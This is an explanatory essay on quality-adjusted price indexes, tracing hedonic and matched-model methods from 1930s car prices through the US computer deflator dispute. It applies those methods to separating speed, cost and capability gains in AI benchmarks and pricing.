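# Separating speed and cost gains from capability growth in measures of AI progress

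## Price indexes, quality adjustment and the ways AI can improve

Researchers measure AI progress by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), the price of using a model, the speed of its answers and the length of the jobs it can finish. These numbers can improve for different reasons, and a single line on a chart often mixes several of them. A company may put last year's model on better chips and charge less for it. A competitor may train a small model that matches the old test score at a fraction of the cost. A developer may run a model ten times as long on every question, which raises both the score and the bill. Some new models can also do things that no earlier model could do at any price.

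Economists had the same difficulty measuring price changes for cars in the 1930s, and later for computers, because the products kept changing. They developed quality-adjusted price indexes, which researchers have begun to apply to AI.

### Prices when the product changes

A price index summarizes changes in many prices as one number. The best-known kind, the Laspeyres index, tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods in the amounts people bought in an earlier period (glossary of the Brookings Institution's *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, 2018). If the basket cost $200 last year and costs $210 now, the index rises from 100 to 105.

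A deflator is a price index that statisticians use to turn spending into quantities. Suppose a country's spending on computers rises from $100 million to $110 million while the price index for computers falls from 100 to 80. Dividing $110 million by 0.8 gives $137.5 million at the old prices, so the country bought 37.5% more computing. If the index wrongly showed no change in price, the measured increase would be only 10%. Groshen, Moyer and colleagues warn in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* that such errors carry over into official figures for real output and productivity.

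The classic example of such an error comes from cars. *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples* (1939), by Andrew Court, an economist at the American car makers' trade association, compared the 1925 and 1935 cars of one leading make. The coupe had gone from $545 to $495, the two-door sedan from $605 to $510 and the four-door from $685 to $575, falls of 9% to 16%. The 1935 sedan was also some 800 pounds heavier, the car's top speed had doubled, and the price now included more than $100 of equipment that the 1925 price did not, such as a $15 speedometer. Yet the official price index for that make rose 45% over the same ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that compiles price indexes, had been identifying cars by brand name alone, so its index jumped by 10% or 15% whenever the maker moved the starter or the battery from the list of extras into the published price,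 or back out.

A plain average price can also fall because the mix of products has changed. *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles* (Griliches, 1961) reports that the average list price of American four-door sedans fell 12% in a year, from $3,180 in 1959 to $2,800 in 1960. This was mainly because carmakers had introduced compact cars and were offering fewer expensive models. Buyers who wanted the same full-size sedan as before gained little from the drop.

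For simple goods, choosing a better unit solves the problem. Court recalls that early index makers priced bread by the loaf, although they knew that loaves tended to get lighter when flour became more expensive. Later they priced it by the pound. For trucks, an index might use the price per ton of rated load. Passenger cars have no such unit because people want them for many things at once.

### The matched-model index

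Statisticians usually deal with changing products by comparing each product only with itself. To build a matched-model index, they take the products on sale in both of two months, average their price changes, and link these averages into a chain over time. They don't need to measure quality, because a given model is the same product in March as in April. Wasshausen and Moulton (2006), in *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP*, consider this approach well suited to goods whose quality changes little or not at all.

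A matched-model index works for fast-changing goods only if old and new models compete on price while both are on sale. Suppose a carmaker brings out a better car at the old car's price. If dealers then have to mark down the old car to sell it, the markdown enters the index, and its size reflects what buyers think the improvement is worth. If the old car's price stays the same until production ends, the index shows no change and misses the improvement. Court accepted comparisons made while both products were on sale, provided they were competitively priced. But mass-produced cars often had no such overlap, because the factory dropped the old design as soon as the new one went into assembly.

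AI models do overlap, but the condition still tends to fail. Zhu (2026) observes in *The Price of Intelligence* that each new model enters the market at a price close to those of the models it surpasses, and that the older models' prices then barely move. A new model also enters a matched-model index only in its second month on sale, when it has an earlier price for comparison, and by then the jump in quality for money has already happened. Zhu illustrates this with made-up data on three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, each introduced at a slightly lower price than the last. The price per unit of capability drops sharply each time a new model arrives, but a matched-model index captures only the slow price changes between arrivals.

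It is debatable how much of this is due to the method. Looking back thirty years after the car study, Griliches (1991), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, thought that a very detailed index of all models might come close to the regression results, or even be better. But the agencies were not building such an index or collecting the data for it, and they added new varieties to their indexes "much too late".

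### The hedonic index

A hedonic index values quality by estimating how much each of a product's characteristics adds to its price. Its basic tool is regression, a statistical method that finds the line that best relates one quantity to others. BLS gives the example of a regression on many men's shirts, which estimates how much of the price is due to long sleeves. Court's example compares two cars that differ only in the motor. If the stronger one has 20 more horsepower and costs $30 more, each extra horsepower costs the buyer $1.50. When dozens of cars differ in several ways, regression estimates a price for every characteristic at the same time. Court took the word "hedonic" from philosophers' discussions of happiness, because the comparison was meant to allow for what a product contributes to its buyers' welfare.

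The version that matters most for AI is the time-dummy regression:

log p = a + b × quality + month effect

Here p is the price of one model in one month, log is the natural logarithm, and the constant a sets the general level of log prices. Quality is the researcher's chosen measure of the product, and b is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of quality among models on sale at the same time. There may be several quality measures, each with its own b. The month effect is the same for every model on sale in a given month. It is zero in the starting month, and in each later month it is how far log prices are above or below their starting level after adjusting for quality. The name comes from "dummy variables", which equal one in their own month and zero in all others. Individual prices will differ slightly from the fitted values, and the regression treats those differences as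 noise.

The month effects are the index. Zhu writes out what moves them from one month to the next:

change in month effect = change in average log price − b × change in average quality

Suppose b is 0.3 and the average quality of the models on sale rises by one unit while their average price stays the same. The month effect then falls by 0.3, which means that a product of given quality has become about 26% cheaper. If quality rises enough, the hedonic index can fall even when the average price rises. Any error in b or in the measure of quality therefore causes an error in the index.

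A fall of x in logs multiplies the price by e (about 2.718) to the power −x. Zhu's main estimate for AI services is a fall of 0.51 a year in logs, which multiplies prices by 0.60 each year, a fall of about 40%. Log and percentage changes nearly agree when they are small, so a log fall of 0.07 is a fall of about 7%. The gap widens for larger changes. A halving is 0.69 in logs, and a tenfold fall is 2.30. Economists use logs despite this because log rates add up over time and percentages don't. Two years at 0.51 make 1.02, or a total fall of 64%, whereas adding 40% and 40% would wrongly give 80%.

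Pooling many months in one time-dummy regression is a problem because it forces b to be the same for all of them, although the market may value quality differently at the end than at the start. *Hedonic Imputation versus Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes* (Diewert, Heravi and Silver, 2009) compares this method with hedonic imputation, which lets b change in each period. To compare two periods, hedonic imputation adjusts the prices for quality twice, once with each period's b, and averages the two results. A simpler solution is to run the time-dummy regression on short stretches of time and link the results.

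### Court, Griliches and Rosen

Court had already taken that simpler approach in 1939. He first charted prices using weight as the only measure of quality. An extra 1,000 pounds went with roughly a doubling of price, and the price of a car of a given weight fell by about 45% between 1925 and 1935. He then ran five regressions with weight, wheelbase and horsepower, each covering a pair of years. He found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 12.4% a year in 1920–25, a little over 7% a year until 1935 and 2.5% a year until 1937, then rose by 2.5% a year. The idea of using market prices to determine how much each characteristic counts came from Sidney Wilcox, chief statistician of the bureau whose car index Court was attacking.

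Court's linked regressions take the index from 100 in 1920 to 23.10 in 1937, according to Goodman (1998), in *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis*. Goodman found Court's worksheets in a university archive and reran the numbers in several ways. List prices fell 35% from 1925 to 1935. Court's index and Goodman's four alternatives put the quality-adjusted fall between 50% and 57%, so for these cars the details of the regression mattered much less than the decision to adjust for quality. Part of the fall reflected a general drop in prices. In constant dollars, a 1939 car cost 35% of what a car of the same quality had cost in 1920, compared with 24.3% in nominal dollars.

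Court had limited confidence in his three characteristics, which were weight, length and power. Buyers don't want weight for its own sake, and Court acknowledged that a complete analysis would give it a negative value. He used it because heavier cars tended to be better in ways that were harder to measure. In a comment printed with the paper, Louis Bean, an economist at the US farm agency, criticized the method on two grounds. First, the characteristics rise and fall together, so a regression has trouble telling which of them buyers are paying for, even when it fits the data well. Second, consumers change along with cars. A driver in 1939 expected more than a driver in 1919, and might be no more satisfied with a much better car. The first problem is common in regression and also applies to AI benchmarks, since a model that does well on one usually does well on others. Solving the second would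 require measuring happiness, which a price index can't do.

The method then went almost unused for twenty years. Goodman guesses that one reason was the equipment, since a single regression with a hundred observations was a major undertaking on an office calculator.

Griliches took it up again with between 50 and 103 sedans for each year studied, and asked how much of the large rise in average car prices between 1950 and 1960 was due to better cars. With each characteristic valued at its 1950 price, improvements accounted for all of the rise, and the quality-adjusted index fell. With 1960 prices, they accounted for a little over half. The prices of some characteristics, such as horsepower, had dropped sharply in between, so a powerful engine counted for much more at the 1950 prices. Both calculations are sound. Any index of a basket gives different results with an early basket and a late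 one, and the gap is widest when the product changes fast.

Griliches interpreted such numbers narrowly. Suppose clothes with one union label sell for 5% more than clothes without, and clothes with three labels sell for 15% more. The regression will predict that two labels add about 10%, even if laboratory tests find no difference between any of the garments. Griliches did not consider this a defect, because the method is meant to answer only "a relatively modest question", namely what a product would have cost if it had been on sale, and not whether buyers are right to pay that much. In 1991 he described the purpose as estimating "missing" prices. The 1961 paper did not yet recommend the method for routine official use. The US national accounts adopted it for computers only in 1986, after long resistance and a dispute over whether quality should mean what a product costs to make or what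 it does for the user.

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, gave the regression coefficients an economic interpretation. In Rosen's model, each buyer has a highest price they would pay for any bundle of characteristics, and each seller has a lowest price they would accept for making it. These prices vary because buyers differ in taste and income and sellers differ in their costs. At market prices, each buyer chooses the bundle they like best and each seller chooses the most profitable one to make. They trade where the buyer's curve of highest prices just touches the seller's curve of lowest prices. The curve of market prices against quality passes through all these points.

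At any point on the schedule, the price of a little more quality equals its value to the buyer at that point and its cost to the seller, but not necessarily its value or cost to anyone else. Rosen therefore concluded that estimated hedonic functions typically identify "neither demand nor supply". The schedule does show the cost of quality if all sellers have the same costs, and its value to buyers if all buyers are alike. In general, though, b is an equilibrium price, and we can't interpret it as the cost of making a better product or the benefit of having one.

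Rosen's result assumes competition among many buyers and sellers, with so many varieties on offer that choice is practically continuous. The market for AI models fits that description poorly. Zhu points out that the price schedule may be far from cost where companies subsidise their prices or set them strategically. A hedonic index of AI prices still describes what a given quality sells for, which is all a deflator requires, but it is much weaker evidence of how much cheaper AI has become to produce.

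### Four kinds of gain in AI

Training sets a model's weights, the large set of numbers that defines it. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Companies charge for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The price per task is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish the task, so it can rise even when the token price falls. If a model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the same work costs twice as much.

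A serving gain is a lower cost or higher speed from running the same weights better or on better chips. An efficiency gain is a new model reaching, at lower cost, a score that older models had already reached. A spending gain is a higher score from spending more on each answer, usually by letting the model reason longer before it replies. A capability gain is a higher score at the same budget, or a score that no earlier system reached at any budget tried.

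An invented example shows how far the usual measures can differ. In the first year there is one model on the market, A. It scores 60 on a test, and a run through the test costs $10. A year later the choice looks like this:

| | Score | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first year | 60 | $10 |
| Model A, second year | 60 | $5 |
| Model C (small, new) | 60 | $2 |
| Model D (new) | 75 | $10 |
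| Model D with long reasoning | 85 | $60 |

A matched-model index can use only model A, the one model on sale in both years, and the index falls 50%. The fixed-score price is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score. For a score of 60, it falls 80%, from $10 to $2, because model C reaches that score for $2. The fixed-budget score is the best score that any available model reaches within a given cost. For a budget of $10, it rises from 60 to 75. The best score at any cost rises from 60 to 85.

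All four figures are correct, but each measures something different. The 50% matters to a firm that has built its software around model A and can't easily switch. The 80% matters to someone with a routine job for which a score of 60 is good enough. The rise from 60 to 75 matters to a customer with a fixed budget and harder problems, and the rise to 85 matters to anyone who wants to know what AI can now do at any price.

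A time-dummy regression that leaves out the long-reasoning run and uses the test score as the measure of quality gives another figure. In the second year the fitted line passes through D and, at a score of 60, through $3.16, the geometric mean of A's $5 and C's $2. That is 68% below the $10 of a year earlier, a fall of 1.15 in logs. The fall lies between the matched-model and fixed-score figures because the regression counts A and C equally. In Rosen's market A and C could not both sell at these prices for long, because buyers consider only the cheaper of two products with identical characteristics. If customers keep paying $5 for A, either A has some merit that the test doesn't measure or they have not yet switched. The two explanations require different indexes, and prices alone can't show which is right.

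Most of the changes are easy to sort into the four kinds of gain. C is an efficiency gain, and D at $10 is a capability gain. A's cheaper run looks like a serving gain, though the table shows prices rather than costs, and the company may simply have accepted a smaller profit. The score of 85 is harder to classify. D's last ten points came from spending six times as much, so they are a spending gain for D. But how much of the rise to 85 was new ability depends on what A would have scored in the first year with $60 of reasoning, which the table doesn't show. If A would have stopped at 62, nearly all of the 25-point rise was new ability. If A would have reached 80, 20 of those points were already available a year earlier to anyone willing to pay for them. Griliches used regression to fill in missing prices, but this missing score can be measured directly by running the old model again with the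 larger budget.

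## The American computer price index and the dispute over its use

Until 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, treated business purchases of computers as if computer prices never changed. It set the price at 100 in every year. A machine that cost $1 million in 1984 therefore counted as the same amount of investment as one that cost $1 million in 1972, however much faster it was. In December 1985 BEA replaced this assumption with a quality-adjusted price index, which it had developed with IBM.

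The new index greatly increased the measured growth in business purchases of computers. David Cartwright of the Bureau of Economic Analysis published the figures in the March 1986 issue of its *Survey of Current Business*. With 1982 as 100, the new deflator fell from 408.1 in 1972 to 68.5 in 1984, or about 14% a year. Corrected estimates in the same issue imply that business spending on computers rose 4.8-fold, from about $5.9 billion in 1977 to $28.3 billion in 1984. Under the old assumption of constant prices, the quantity of computing bought also rose 4.8-fold. Under the new deflator, which fell from 199.7 to 68.5 over those years, it rose 14-fold.

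Economists estimated such indexes for computers long before BEA used one. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000) lists a 1967 study by Gregory Chow, who found that the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell 21% a year between 1960 and 1965. Other researchers later estimated falls of 27% a year for 1953–72 and 22% a year for 1951–84. The accounts had assumed constant prices through a period when every study on that list found steep declines.

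The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had started its own research when IBM offered to share its results. BEA (1986) published the IBM study, by Rosanne Cole and five colleagues, in January, along with an explanation of hedonic methods by Jack Triplett, a BEA economist.

### Speed, memory and price

Cole and colleagues estimated separate indexes for processors, disk drives, printers and display terminals. Customers by then bought most of their equipment piece by piece, and it is easier to list the important characteristics of a disk drive than those of a whole computer system. But some improvements, such as easier installation and better reliability, belong to the system and don't appear in any list of component characteristics, so the researchers expected their indexes to understate progress.

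The IBM study defined a processor as the cabinet that holds the central processing unit and main memory, and described it by its speed and memory. Memory was easy to measure in megabytes, but speed was harder. Earlier studies had often used the time a machine takes for one instruction, such as an addition, although real jobs mix many kinds of instruction. The IBM study used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), weighting each kind of instruction by how often it occurs in a typical set of jobs.

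Even MIPS ratings aren't comparable between machines of different designs, because one design may need more instructions than another to do the same job. The authors therefore converted the ratings:

equivalent MIPS = rated MIPS × (instructions the reference machine needs ÷ instructions this machine needs)

If a machine runs at 10 MIPS but needs 2 billion instructions for a job that the reference machine finishes in 1 billion, its equivalent rating is 5. An AI model's tokens per second need the same correction, since one model may use several times as many tokens as another on the same task. Both corrections depend on which jobs the researcher picks. To ensure consistent ratings, Cole and colleagues restricted the processor sample to IBM and three makers of compatible machines, which left 67 models and 296 yearly observations from 1972 to 1984.

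Their preferred regression for processors was:

log price = constant + 0.78 × log speed + 0.22 × log memory + effect of year and technology

The coefficients give proportional effects because price, speed and memory are all in logs. Doubling the speed multiplies the price by 2 to the power 0.78, an increase of about 72%. Doubling the memory adds about 16%. Doubling both doubles the price, since the two coefficients add up to one. Statistical tests did not reject a sum of one for any of the four kinds of equipment.

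The technology effect was the main novelty. Hedonic regressions normally assume that two products with the same characteristics sell for the same price at the same time. The IBM economists doubted this for computers, because new technology arrived faster than the prices of old machines could adjust. They sorted processors into eight classes by the memory they used, from magnetic cores to 64-kilobit chips, and allowed each class its own price level in each year. In 1975, processors with 2-kilobit chips cost 69% more than processors of the same speed and memory built with that year's best technology. Older technology was usually more expensive, but its price then fell quickly until it matched that of the newer technology or the machines went out of production.

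This also happened with models A and C in the invented AI example, where customers paid $5 for one model and $2 for another with the same score. Cole and colleagues attributed the price gap between computers to a market that had not yet settled. But they had only list prices, and computer sellers commonly gave discounts. If sellers discounted their older machines more heavily, some of the gap existed only in the list prices. Cole and colleagues acknowledged that a convincing case would need the prices customers actually paid.

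### Four indexes from the same data

The study calculated a matched-model index and three hedonic indexes for each kind of equipment. The regression index comes directly from the year and technology effects and gives every model equal weight. The characteristics index treats speed and memory as goods with separate prices. By this method, one MIPS of processor speed cost $1.88 million in 1972 and $220,000 in 1984, while the price of a megabyte of main memory fell from $501,000 to $25,000. The composite index uses actual prices for models sold in both years of a comparison, and uses the regression only to estimate the missing price when a model was sold in just one of those years.

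| Average change per year, 1972–84 | Matched-model | Composite | Characteristics | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | −8.5% | −17.8% | −17.6% | −19.2% |
| Disk drives | −6.9% | −12.6% | −12.6% | −16.9% |
| Printers | −3.5% | −13.7% | −10.4% | −15.5% |
| Displays | −1.3% | −7.3% | −7.7% | −7.3% |

Over the twelve years, the matched-model index for processors fell 66% and the composite index fell 91%. The gap opened mainly when new technology arrived. Between 1978 and 1980, as processors with the 64-kilobit chip reached the market, the composite index fell 39% and the matched-model index fell 22%. In 1983 and 1984, when no new processor technology appeared, the matched-model index fell slightly faster than the composite. Similarly, a wave of cheap, mostly imported printers cut the composite printer index by 73% from 1982 to 1984, but the matched-model printer index fell only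 about 10%, because the new models had no earlier prices to compare.

BEA chose the composite index. Cartwright reasoned that matching holds every characteristic constant, including those no one has measured, so an index should use it wherever a match exists. The regression covers the models without a match. Triplett pointed out that Chow's index for processors had worked the same way.

The index covered only part of the market. In 1984 the types of equipment in the IBM samples made up about 44% of the value of computer shipments. The study left out small processors, personal computers and small disk drives, which made up about 30%. To check whether a sample of IBM machines and their imitators was typical, BEA ran a similar regression on 187 models from 17 manufacturers. Cartwright considered the results close to IBM's. The speed coefficients were close, at 0.76 and 0.78, but BEA's memory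 coefficient was 0.12, little more than half of IBM's 0.22. BEA's regression also lacked the technology classes and explained 79% of the variation in log prices, compared with 97% for IBM's. The check supports the general size of the price decline more than the exact value of memory.

### Denison's objection

The best-known critic was Edward Denison, a former associate director of BEA in charge of the national accounts. He made his case in a 1989 book on productivity and again at a workshop in Washington in March 1990. Foss, Manser and Young, in their *Introduction* to the workshop's papers, describe the workshop's purpose as finding ways for the statistical agencies to apply new research on prices. In the *Panel Discussion* by Denison, Hulten and colleagues, Denison began by noting that the computer deflator fell 91% between 1973 and 1988, while the deflator for business output as a whole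 rose 138%. Relative to other prices, a computer of a given quality cost 4% as much in 1988 as in 1973.

Denison accepted that computers had become more useful, but disputed what statisticians should count as more capital. In his view, the accounts compare different goods by what they cost in a common base period, so a machine that costs twice as much to make as another is twice as much product. A better machine is therefore more product only to the extent that it would have cost more to make in that period. By this reasoning, if engineers make a computer faster at no extra cost, society has gained knowledge but has not put more resources into computers.

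The distinction matters in Denison's field, the study of economic growth, which tries to separate growth due to saving from growth due to better knowledge. A firm that spends $1 million on a computer uses resources that could have produced $1 million of consumer goods, whether the machine is fast or slow. If a faster machine helps the firm produce more, Denison wanted to count the extra output as a result of better knowledge. With BEA's index, the same spending buys far more "capital", so growth that came from better engineering appears to come from investment.

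Denison preferred to deflate investment by the prices of consumer goods, which measures the consumption people gave up. His second choice, within BEA's existing system, was an index that links old and new models when both are on sale. BEA had published such an index for computers, and it fell sharply, though much less than the one in the accounts. Denison thought even this index fell too fast, because BEA linked new models as soon as they appeared, and new models tend to start at a high price while the maker is still removing faults and producing few units.

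Denison argued that BEA's index measured neither what computers cost nor what they contribute to production. Suppose two new computers each do twice as much work as an old one, but the first needs half as much labor as the old machine and the second needs twice as much. Output per worker is four times as high with the first as with the second. BEA's method counts both as twice the old computer, because it considers speed and memory and ignores everything else that goes into the work. Denison also doubted that the extra computing was worth as much as the earlier computing, because people put computers to less valuable uses as the price drops, and many buyers pay for features they never use.

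### Cost to the maker and value to the buyer

Triplett had already answered part of this in 1986. He argued that the computer industry's product is speed and memory, and that the "box" is only the package in which they are sold. He compared the box to a cart that a grocer has already loaded with food. As in Rosen's model, the price of each characteristic in a competitive market reflects both its cost to the maker and its value to the user, so the old argument over whether quality means cost or usefulness matters much less.

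Triplett listed some exceptions. Legally required pollution controls add to the production cost of a car without making it better transport. Where a few sellers dominate, they may set prices according to what buyers will pay, so that the price of a characteristic reflects its value to users but not its production cost. Some characteristics are also false, in that they predict price without being what buyers are paying for. In one study of refrigerators, the number of ice-cube trays was among the best predictors of price, and the regression valued a tray at far more than its shop price, because trays happened to come with better refrigerators. Benchmark scores could mislead in the same way if developers train models for a particular test and raise the score without improving the ability that buyers want.

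A price consists of a cost and a markup, so a hedonic coefficient reflects both. The price of extra speed can fall because chips have become cheaper to make, or because a rival has released a fast machine and the existing seller has to cut its margin. A coefficient may therefore change from year to year, or have an unexpected sign, even if the regression is sound. Because it can change, researchers should re-estimate it often.

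At the workshop, Griliches defended the index more bluntly, saying that people had been making these complaints for thirty years. Statisticians already adjust the price of a coffee blend when its share of chicory changes, and he saw no difference in principle between that and adjusting a computer's price for the size of its disk. Some car buyers don't care about upholstery, but enough do to give it a market price. Griliches also cited new evidence on personal computers, whose prices fell about 20% a year in a matched-model index and about 30% in the hedonic indexes. Weighting models by their sales addresses Denison's concern about high introductory prices, because a machine that few people have bought yet then has little effect on the index.

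Griliches thought hedonic indexes were more likely to understate progress. Suppose that only small computers are on sale one year, and a larger one appears the next year at exactly the price the regression would have predicted. The index shows no change, but buyers who wanted the larger machine have gained, because they could not get it at any price the year before. The same problem applies to capability gains in AI. A regression can predict a price for a model more capable than any before it only by extrapolating beyond the range of products it was fitted on.

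To make the disagreement more precise, suppose an old computer sells for $1 million. A new one has the same memory but runs twice as fast. It costs the same to make as the old one and sells for the same price.

On Denison's view, the two machines are the same amount of product because they cost the same, so the price index doesn't change. On a pure performance view, which counts only speed, the price of computing has halved. With IBM's coefficients, twice the speed with unchanged memory is worth 72% more, so the quality-adjusted price falls by 42%.

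The production-cost rule gives different answers depending on what the maker is supposed to produce. Building the new box in the base period, given today's design, would have cost $1 million, which implies no quality change. Producing that much speed with the technology of the base period would have cost a good deal more, so most of the improvement counts as quality change. Denison recognized the difference and accused BEA of measuring the cost of the characteristics when it should have measured the cost of the computers. Triplett thought the characteristics were the right thing to cost, and he too could claim to be measuring production cost.

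At the workshop, Denison reported another way around the problem that Triplett had suggested. If the market is in equilibrium, today's prices are proportional to both current costs and current usefulness, so an index that uses the latest year as its base should give the same result on either view. Denison replied that machines from earlier years are no longer on sale, and the two sides would estimate differently what they would cost today. The further back the index goes, the more of these estimates it needs.

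Charles Hulten, another member of the panel, thought that both sides were right about different questions. When technology improves, output rises at once, and firms then invest part of the extra income in more capital, which raises output again. Griliches wanted to know how much the technology itself improved, which leaves out the second rise, while Denison wanted to know how much of the growth would not have happened without the improvement, which includes it.

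The performance side has the better case when the index is used as a deflator. Denison's approach works for a computer that a firm buys, because the benefit of the extra speed eventually appears in the firm's output. But a household that buys a faster computer sells no output, so the benefit would not appear anywhere in the accounts. Denison accepted that consumers' computers were a problem and proposed treating them like other consumer goods, if people could agree on what that meant.

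The rule would also leave out most of what people mean by progress in AI. In the invented example, with prices standing in for costs, Model A's price drops from $10 to $5, and Denison's rule counts the full drop because the product is the same. Model C has the same score as A but costs $2, so it counts as 40% of a unit of A. Model D costs $10, so it counts as two units of A, whatever it scores. The price index therefore includes the serving gain but omits the efficiency and capability gains, which may be exactly what customers are paying for.

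BLS was meanwhile developing its own computer index, from a starting point closer to Denison's. *An experimental price index for the computer industry* (Sinclair and Catron, 1990) describes a pilot study, begun in 1987, that set out to measure the cost of improvements in computers and remove it from reported prices. BLS began publishing quality-adjusted producer prices for computers in 1991. According to *BEA Deflators for Information & Communications Tech. Goods & Services*, these replaced methods that relied more on judgment, which BEA had been using for its quarterly figures.

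### How fixed weights exaggerated growth

Griliches did agree with Denison that the computer index had too much influence on measured growth. He blamed the way BEA combined computers with everything else. At the time, BEA calculated each year's real output by valuing quantities at 1982 prices. A computer bought in 1988 was counted at what it would have cost in 1982, when computing was more than three times as expensive relative to other goods.

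Suppose an economy spends $10 on computers and $90 on everything else. Each year the price of computers halves and people buy twice as many, so they still spend $10 on them. Nothing else changes. At the old prices, the first year's new quantities are worth $20 + $90 = $110, up 10% from $100. At the new prices, they are worth $10 + $90 = $100, up 5.3% from the $5 + $90 = $95 that the old quantities would be worth. A chain-type index takes the geometric mean of the two growth rates, 7.6%, then repeats the calculation for the next pair of years using those years' prices.

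| Measured growth of the whole economy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the prices of year 0 | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| At the prices of year 3 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Chained, with prices of adjacent years | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

This economy changes in the same way every year, but only the chained index shows constant growth. When output is valued at early prices, growth seems to accelerate until computers make up almost half of "real" output, though people never spend more than a tenth of their money on them. Using late prices instead shows almost no growth in the early years.

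Both errors occurred in the US accounts. Denison calculated that in 1973 computers' share of output at current prices was seven times their weight at 1982 prices. By 1988 their weight was three and one-third times their share. The accounts therefore understated the contribution of computers before 1982 and overstated it afterwards, which made the recent record look better compared with the past.

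BEA switched its main measures of real output to chain-type indexes in a general revision of the accounts, released in January 1996 according to the contents page of its *Survey of Current Business*. Landefeld and Grimm date the change to 1995, the year BEA had planned for it. The new method lowered average growth in the expansion from early 1991 to mid-1995 by 0.5 percentage points a year. Falling computer prices accounted for about 0.3 points of that reduction, which did not depend on any change to the computer price index.

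Chaining also addresses part of Denison's complaint about less valuable uses. When a price drop leads a firm to use computers for jobs that weren't worthwhile before, a chained total values the extra computing at prices close to those the firm was willing to pay, whereas a fixed-weight total values it at the old, high price.

### What quality adjustment added to GDP

The question drew more attention in the late 1990s, when US growth picked up and some observers suspected that hedonic indexes had produced the improvement. Landefeld and Grimm, who worked at BEA and were defending its methods, compared 1973–95 with 1995–99. Average real GDP growth rose by 1.37 percentage points, from 2.78% to 4.15% a year. Investment in computers and software accounted for 0.44 points of that increase, as its contribution rose from 0.24 to 0.68 points. BEA had also extended its computer prices back to 1959,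 so a change of method partway through could not explain the pickup.

These contributions include actual spending as well as quality adjustment. To isolate the effect of quality adjustment, Landefeld and Grimm compared BEA's hedonic index with average prices per machine, which make no allowance for quality. The average price of a personal computer fell 7.7% a year in 1995–99, while the hedonic index fell 33.3%. Multiplying the 25.6-point difference by computers' share of the economy suggests that quality adjustment added at most about a quarter of a percentage point a year to GDP growth. The calculation is rough, but it seems unlikely that a product with such a small share of spending produced most of a 1.37-point acceleration.

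Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) give a larger figure for hardware, 0.46 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, more than five times its earlier level. Their figure is the contribution of computers as an input used to produce other things, while Landefeld and Grimm's 0.37 points is the contribution of new computers to the economy's output. Neither figure estimates how much hedonic methods added.

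Ana Aizcorbe, Carol Corrado and Mark Doms tested the regression more directly. They built a matched-model index for personal computers from quarterly prices and sales, and compared it with a hedonic index for the same period, the end of 1994 to the end of 1998. For desktops, the matched-model index fell 30.6% a year and the hedonic index fell 31.0%. For notebooks, they fell 24.6% and 26.3%.

This is very different from the IBM results, where the matched-model index for processors fell less than half as fast as the hedonic indexes. The new index used frequent data and current sales weights, and sellers marked down Pentium I machines when Pentium II machines came out, so the old models' prices reflected the arrival of the new ones. Griliches's guess that a detailed enough matched-model index could do as well as a regression was correct for this market. It probably won't be correct for AI services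 if, as Zhu observes, the prices of older models barely move when a better model arrives.

Landefeld and Grimm also disputed the common impression that hedonic methods always lower measured inflation. By 2000 BEA was using price indexes based on these methods for 18% of GDP. The methods slightly raised measured inflation for video recorders and rents, and their effect was small for most of the products covered, though not for computers. Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport, who re-estimated the value of each characteristic every year, found an even faster fall in personal computer prices than BEA did, 39.8% a year in 1995–99 compared with 33.3%.

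Other parts of the accounts still used something like the production-cost rule. BEA deflated the software that companies wrote for themselves by the cost of writing it, which assumes roughly zero productivity growth. About 20% of GDP still depended on methods based on costs or inputs. Landefeld and Grimm argued that these methods probably understated growth and that critics of the computer index had overlooked this.

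Comparisons between countries are harder, because a difference in statistical method can look like a difference in economic performance. Suppose two countries each increase their spending on computers by 10% in a year. One uses a deflator that falls 24%, as the US deflator for computers and related equipment did on average in 1995–99, and the other assumes constant prices. The first will report that its real investment in computers grew 45%, and the second will report 10%, even if they bought identical machines.

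Correcting the other country's accounts with the American index can create a new error. Most other countries in 2000 still used fixed weights, which would give the falling computer price too much influence. The effect on GDP also depends on where the computers come from. If a country imports all of its machines, a lower deflator raises real investment and real imports by the same amount. GDP excludes imports, so its growth hardly changes even if measured investment rises a lot.

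### Which industry gets the credit

The choice of index affected industry statistics more than GDP, because computers are a much larger part of manufacturing than of the whole economy. US government figures showed that productivity grew equally fast in manufacturing and in the rest of business from 1948 to 1973, and then much faster in manufacturing in the 1980s. Denison (1989), in *Estimates of Productivity Change by Industry*, questioned whether this shift was real and traced much of manufacturing's lead to the treatment of computers. A single industry with a rapidly falling deflator accounted for a large part of the improvement, but someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that factories in general were doing well.

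Thomas Rymes showed at the workshop how the credit for productivity growth moves between industries. When statisticians lower the price index for computers, the measured output and productivity of computer makers go up. Firms that use computers then appear to have more capital but the same output, so their measured productivity goes down. If computers improved mainly because of better chips, a quality-adjusted index for chips moves the credit from computer makers to chip makers, and an index for the ceramic materials in chips would move some of it to the suppliers of those materials. Rymes preferred a measure that follows productivity through the whole chain of suppliers, because it hardly changes when someone revises one of these indexes.

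Adjusting computer prices for quality but not component prices can badly distort measured value added. Suppose a computer maker sells $100 of computers in each of two years and buys $60 of components each year. Its value added, sales minus components, is $40. If the quality-adjusted price of computers falls 20% in the second year, real output rises to $125 at first-year prices. If statisticians assume that component prices stayed the same, real value added is $125 − $60 = $65, an increase of 63%. But if the computers improved because their components did, and the quality-adjusted price of components also fell 20%, the firm used $75 of components at first-year prices. Real value added is then $125 − $75 = $50, an increase of 25%.

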